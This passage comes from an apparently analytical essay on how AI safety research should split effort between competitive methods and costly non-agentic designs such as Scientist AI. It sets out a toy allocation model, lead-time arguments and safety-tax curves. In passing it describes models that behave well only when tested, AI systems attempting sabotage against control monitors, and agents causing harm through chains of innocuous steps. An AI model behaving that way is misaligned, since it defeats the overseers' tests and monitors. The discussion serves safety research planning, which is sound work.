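The annual reviews and the two lists of research priorities don't record why individual researchers chose their work, so the causes above are mostly inferred from who worked on what. But Ngo gave competitiveness as one reason for advising technical researchers to concentrate on agents, and Christiano made it a requirement. Along with Open Philanthropy's preference for efficient moonshots, these are the clearest signs that the premise influenced research priorities.

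Others accepted that safety is expensive without concluding that researchers should avoid expensive designs. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) told an audience of researchers that keeping a human in the loop would become "really, really expensive". He added that developers have too little incentive to invest in preventing human extinction, because such safety is a common good. These claims are close to the first two steps of the competitiveness argument, but Krueger used them to argue that AI safety is not purely a technical problem.

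Conjecture's supporters could treat the need for regulation as a reason to do the research. In Gavin's summary, a limited system that proved useful would make banning unlimited ones "more politically feasible". The summary gives no evidence for this, but people who believed it had a reason to work on cognitive emulation even if such systems could never win customers from agents.

On this evidence, the competitiveness objection probably reduced interest in oracles and services, since critics raised it against both designs for years. It explains much less of the low interest in microscope AI, which lacked adequate tools, or in cognitive emulation, which one company developed largely in private. Scientist AI is too new for its 2025 staff numbers to show much about whether the objection deterred researchers.

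LawZero's expansion could better test whether the competitiveness objection deterred researchers. If LawZero fills its new posts before anyone has measured its design's alignment tax, the earlier shortage of researchers was probably due more to a lack of funding and jobs than to the objection. If suitable candidates turn the posts down because they expect no company to use the result, the objection has deterred more people than the written record suggests.

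## Whether current research hedges against both kinds of world

A small agenda can still be the right size. Even ten people working on designs that need developers to accept a large alignment tax may be too many if developers will never agree to it, and a hundred may be too few if an agreement is likely. The right number also depends on how the field spreads its other people and money across safety research. A research portfolio hedges against both kinds of world if it would give people something useful whether or not developers agree.

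### An illustrative model

A small model helps to show which judgements matter most. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Safety research can be divided into two kinds by the alignment tax of the methods it produces. Developers will use low-tax methods in any world, but they will use high-tax designs only in a high-coordination world, which has probability q. Most non-agentic designs are probably high-tax, though nobody has measured their taxes.

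Assume that the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. Four times as many people then produce twice as much, because the first to arrive take the best problems. Assume also that the two kinds are equally promising, so that equal numbers of people would produce equally valuable results if developers used them. With A people on cheap methods and B on costly designs, the expected value is

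V = √A + q√B.

The best split follows from what one more person would add to each side:

1. One more person on cheap methods adds about 1/(2√A).
2. One more person on costly designs adds about q/(2√B), because developers use the results only with probability q.
3. If one of these is larger, moving somebody to that side raises the total. At the best split they are equal, so 1/(2√A) = q/(2√B).
4. Rearranging gives √A/√B = 1/q, and squaring both sides gives A/B = 1/q².

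If q is 0.2, the best ratio of people working on competitive methods to people working on less competitive designs is 25 to 1. In a field of 1,040 people, 1,000 would work on the competitive methods and 40, or about 4%, on the less competitive designs. If q is 0.5, the best ratio is 4 to 1, and 20% of the field would work on the less competitive designs.

Costly designs might be more promising than cheap methods, because a developer who can spend freely on safety has more ways to achieve it. If they are twice as promising, the second term becomes 2q√B and the best ratio of cheap to costly is 1/(2q)². At q = 0.2, that ratio is 6.25 to 1, so costly designs get about 14% of the total.

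| Chance of a high-coordination world (q) | Costly designs half as promising | Equally promising | Twice as promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 20% | 50% |

These shares also depend heavily on the square-root assumption. If every doubling of staff adds the same amount of value, the best ratio of work on competitive methods to work on less competitive designs is 1/q, which gives the less competitive designs 17% at q = 0.2. If returns don't diminish, everyone should work on competitive methods unless the less competitive designs are at least 1/q times as promising. Nobody knows which curve fits safety research, so the model can't determine an exact share.

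### Evidence about q from late 2026

Nobody can measure q directly, but AI companies have recently shown some willingness to make sacrifices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but he still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to form internal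 safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these steps yet makes all leading developers accept large sacrifices, because Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, OpenAI's limits are still a proposal, and auditors are a small expense for companies of this size. The steps justify raising q somewhat, but they don't make a high-coordination world the more likely one.

### The model's shares and the measured ones

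Based on Arb Research's staff estimates, Scientist AI accounted for at most 0.6% of the field's staff in 2025, or 1.2% if everyone else was counted twice. If the lines of research are equally promising, those shares would be optimal in the model when q is about 8% or 11%, respectively.

Like Scientist AI, the more ambitious forms of guaranteed-safe AI might need an agreement. Together, the two agendas account for between about 0.3% and 6% of the field's researchers, depending on which ends of the estimates are right. The model recommends shares in that range when q is between 6% and 26%, so the headcounts are too rough to establish that the field is badly unbalanced. But even 6% is far below the 20% that the model recommends if an agreement is as likely as not.

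If q is 0.2 and costly designs have 0.6% of the staff, moving to the best split would raise the expected value of all safety research by only 0.7%, because even then costly designs would get only a small share. But the next person to join the field would add about 2.6 times as much by working on costly designs as by working on cheap methods, so the imbalance matters much more to someone choosing a project or a funder paying for a few new posts. If q is 0.5, moving to the best split would raise the total value by about 8%.

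### Overlap and shared failure

The model adds the two kinds of results together, but developers who have a competitive method that works don't need an uncompetitive design as well. Suppose competitive methods have a 0.5 chance of working and uncompetitive designs, independently, have a 0.3 chance. In a high-coordination world, uncompetitive designs then matter only in the half of cases where competitive methods fail, so they add 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the chance of success instead of 0.3. This roughly halves their promise, and at q = 0.2 their best share falls from 4% to about 1%, close to Scientist AI's measured share.

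An agreement could also give researchers more time to test and improve methods that keep AI systems competitive, making those methods more likely to work. If their chance of working rises to 0.7, less competitive designs add only 0.09 to the overall chance of success.

These calculations assume that the two kinds of research fail independently. How much a less competitive design adds also depends on whether the many competitive methods tend to fail together. If ten competitive methods each have a 50% chance of working, any one of them would be enough, and they fail independently, then all ten fail about once in a thousand cases. A less competitive design with a 30% chance of success would then add almost nothing to the overall chance of success.

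Now suppose there is a 40% chance that all ten methods share a flaw that makes them fail, and that each has a 5/6 chance of working if the flaw is absent. Each method still has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 40%. The costly design adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the chance of success, about 400 times as much as before.

Such a flaw is plausible, because a model that recognises when people are testing it, and behaves well only then, could pass many kinds of test at once. It could also earn good ratings in training based on human feedback. Under a plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, staff would audit a model with many methods in parallel and, if they found signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable.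 Changing plans would be easier if another kind of design already existed.

But a less competitive design is a useful hedge only if it doesn't share the flaw that makes competitive designs fail. A predictor without goals would have no reason to behave well only during tests, so Scientist AI might succeed where training an agent to be honest fails. If the problem is instead that nobody can tell what a large neural network has learned, Scientist AI is vulnerable too, and microscope AI would fail outright. Researchers choosing less competitive designs as a hedge should therefore consider what each one depends on, as well as how likely it is to work.

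### Lead time

The model also assumes that researchers must choose before they know which world they are in. If they could do the work after an agreement was reached, waiting would often be better. Paying 40 researchers $300,000 a year each for five years costs $60 million, and at q = 0.2 there is an 80% chance that nobody will use the design they produce.

Waiting for an agreement before starting the research is a mistake if the work takes longer than the agreement lasts. For example, a design might need six years of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before, while the agreement lasts only three years. Researchers would then have to start three years before anyone signed it. Extra money could pay for larger experiments, but they would still have to run one after another.

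An agreement might also come suddenly. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause that year. A worse incident might lead governments to impose far more disruptive measures within months. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review of a proposed slowdown, compares such a sudden change to the Covid lockdowns, which would have seemed impossible shortly beforehand.

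The delays that companies are discussing are far too short for starting a new line of research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

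Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to help build its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

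Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Such an agreement could leave enough time to develop an uncompetitive design from scratch. Starting research early therefore matters most for agreements of intermediate length, perhaps one to five years, which are long enough to use a finished design but too short to develop one.

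Even an agreement meant to last many years may end early. *AI 2040 Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, from the 2030 date the project would otherwise expect. It presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. One author later estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. If the deal starts in 2029 and the risk is the same every year, it has about a 73% chance of surviving five years and a 53% chance of surviving ten. A design that takes ten years to develop would therefore have only about an even chance of being ready in time, while one ready in 2029 could be useful throughout the deal.

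A small team could start now on the experiments that must happen in sequence, and leave full-scale training until an agreement looks likely. The small-model tests that Bengio has planned for Scientist AI would be a start. They would also give governments an estimate of the design's alignment tax before deciding whether to require it.

The agreement also needs preparation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI progress. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Without them, governments could agree to require a less competitive design and still be unable to tell whether everyone was using it.

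### Taxes that change over time

Dividing the possibilities into two kinds of world is a crude simplification, because developers might accept a 20% tax and refuse a 300% one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they would all accept a tax of 20%, a 20% chance that they would accept 100%, and a 5% chance that they would accept 300%. Research that cut a design's tax from 300% to 100% would then make its adoption four times as likely. Work on a high-tax design can therefore be useful if it lowers the tax, even if the design never becomes competitive.

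Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, replaced the single figure with a curve. The curve gives the safety spending required at each level of a technology's capability, as a share of spending on making the technology more powerful. Some problems have a lasting solution. Builders, for example, can keep using fire-resistant materials in larger buildings. In other areas, such as computer security, each advance creates new weaknesses, so the spending never ends. Many problems combine the two, so the required spending peaks and then continues indefinitely at a lower level.

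Cotton-Barratt expected the share of spending needed for safety to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. In an invented example, safety might require 5% of capability spending now, 200% at the peak and 10% afterwards. A world that always spent 30% on safety would be safe before and after the peak but not during it. People would need a costly design only for that period, and an agreement would have to last only until cheaper methods were ready.

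Cotton-Barratt also drew a separate curve for each level of risk, since more spending usually reduces risk without removing it. Someone who expects the world to pay a certain tax can read off how much risk would remain. A costly design may therefore be worth having even if a cheap method would probably work, because governments might pay more to reduce the remaining risk. But when nobody knows how hard a problem is, as may well be the case with AI, the curves lie far apart, so it is hard to say how much a given tax would reduce risk.

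### Spillover

A design that is uncompetitive as a whole can still be useful in a low-coordination world if developers can adopt part of it without becoming much less competitive. The best current example is the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail.

To include this in the model, let s be the fraction of the costly research's value that remains without an agreement. Then q in the formula becomes q + (1 − q)s. If q is 0.2 and s is 0.25, this comes to 0.4, and the best share rises from 4% to about 14%. Even modest spillover can matter more than a large change in the chance of an agreement.

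*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* describes another way to use expensive systems despite competition. If a very safe system costs 100 times as much per action but is needed for only 0.1% of actions, the total cost rises by about 10%. The essay suggests that companies can separate out those actions by learning which tasks are most critical, such as developing and releasing new AI models. They can also arrange their work so that the dangerous part is small, much as a company gives only a few employees direct access to its bank account.

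The calculation depends on critical actions being very rare and recognisable. If 5% of actions need the safer, more expensive system, the total cost becomes nearly six times as large. An agent could also cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary, so a company would send none of them to the safer system. Reserving that system for critical actions therefore works better for a known dangerous decision, such as whether to release a model, than for an agent that might be looking for unguarded ways to cause harm. It also works only if the safer system can do the task.

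### The case for concentrating on cheap methods

Agents are already in wide use, so better monitoring or training can prevent harm this year. Researchers can test these methods on real systems and find their mistakes quickly, whereas research on a less competitive design may run for years before anyone learns whether it works. Methods that keep agents competitive are also useful with or without an agreement.

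Uncompetitive designs also depend on more things going right. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends comparing many plans and favouring those that need the fewest conditions. For an uncompetitive design to be useful under an agreement, the research has to succeed, governments have to agree, the agreement has to hold, and officials have to choose that design. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding is 13%. A competitive method only has to work and attract developers, so its chance would be 36% under the same assumption.

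Someone who wants a high-coordination world might also do more good by campaigning for an agreement than by doing research. One commenter on the AI 2040 plan wrote that the bottleneck is political will, not research. In the model, doubling the chance of a treaty (q) doubles the expected value of costly designs, while doubling the staff working on them raises it by only 41%. But doubling a staff of ten is much easier than doubling the chance of a treaty, and success in either makes the other more valuable.

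### The case against it

Much of the case for cheap methods supports giving them most of the total staff, but not nearly all of the new posts. AI companies need cheap methods for their products and will fund them anyway. If companies already employ 1,000 people on cheap methods and the best split at q = 0.2 is 1,000 to 40, an independent funder with 40 posts to fill should assign all of them to costly designs, even if the funder thinks cheap methods are far more important.

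*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also presents comparing plans as a way to find the biggest hole in a plan. For a field concentrated on methods that barely reduce competitiveness, the obvious hole is that they might all fail. The essay cites a report in which Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios. By the essay's account, they favour building the means to halt AI development because this depends on the fewest conditions. A halt can begin without a safer design, but ending it safely to build more advanced AI will require one.

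Expectations of a race may also help sustain it. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (October 2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon described "almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Each may be right that one person can't stop the race, but if they all therefore work only on methods for a low-coordination world, governments that want to require something safer will have fewer options.

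The case against the current share of research on uncompetitive designs depends mostly on whether competitive methods would fail together and whether uncompetitive designs are useful without an agreement. If the methods fail independently and the designs have no such use, the measured share could be about right at q = 0.2. If the methods have a serious chance of failing together, or if the designs work as guardrails, the share is probably several times too small. Both possibilities seem plausible enough to justify some expansion, especially with money from governments and charities, and the total would still be a small part of the field.

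### One organisation as the hedge

LawZero's new funding could provide much of that expansion. If half of the roughly $200 million from Canada and Germany paid for staff over five years, at $250,000 per person per year, it would fund 80 people. They would make up about 5% of the field by headcount if staffing elsewhere stayed at Arb Research's lowest estimates. That is about the share the model gives for q = 0.2.

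But the model groups all less competitive designs together, and LawZero is working on just one of them. If its assumptions about training an honest predictor are wrong, the whole 5% may fail. Conjecture's closure left cognitive emulation without a developer, and the same could happen to Scientist AI if LawZero lost its funding or changed direction, though others could still build on its published theory.

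Several organisations would usually make a better hedge than one. If one large project has a 30% chance of success and three smaller ones have 15% each, independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the three succeeds. However, three projects testing the same idea are not independent. Splitting the money equally could also leave each team with only enough for small experiments, since Bengio thinks a full-sized Scientist AI would cost billions.

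A better arrangement might leave most of the money with LawZero and give smaller grants to people working on different designs. For instance, one group could build an oracle that works well under Byrnes's rule and measure how much it slows various jobs. Another could try to disprove LawZero's assumptions, which would cost little compared with training a large model. If that group showed convincingly that the assumptions fail, governments would learn early that they needed another option.

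LawZero's turn towards guardrails and agents increases spillover and makes its work more useful if there is no agreement. But it also moves the best-funded non-agentic project towards designs that can compete, while a purely non-agentic design for use under an agreement still has very little support.

Bengio wrote in the letter that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, and he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If they follow this advice, some will move from methods that keep AI competitive to designs that sacrifice competitiveness. Under the model, this shift would help at the current shares, but emptying the companies' safety teams would not, because the competitive methods have to work in both worlds.

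### Coverage of the low-coordination world

Far more people work on methods that sacrifice little competitiveness, but they are spread unevenly across those methods. Arb Research classed two of the largest agendas, iterative alignment and safeguards, as aimed at the average case. It estimated that only 5–50 people work on control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are attempting sabotage, and that 1–10 work on having AI systems supervise others that are improving AI. The latter group is surprisingly small, since AI systems already do a growing share of AI research.

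Some of the large agendas could fail together because they all rely on a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use. Adding another 100 people to them would help less in a low-coordination world than spreading those people across methods with different weaknesses. Control is a good candidate for such a method because it doesn't assume that training has made the model safe, though its monitors might still miss an attack by a much more capable system.

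Companies can add people to this side quickly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects. That is more than ten times Arb Research's lowest staffing estimate for control and at least ten times its highest for Scientist AI.

But AI development is speeding up too. According to ABC News, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety staff grow by 20% in a year while progress doubles in speed, there will be 40% fewer staff hours for each step forward. AI systems can make up some of the difference by doing safety research. But people then have to check that research, few are studying how, and a low-coordination world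 leaves the least time for this work.
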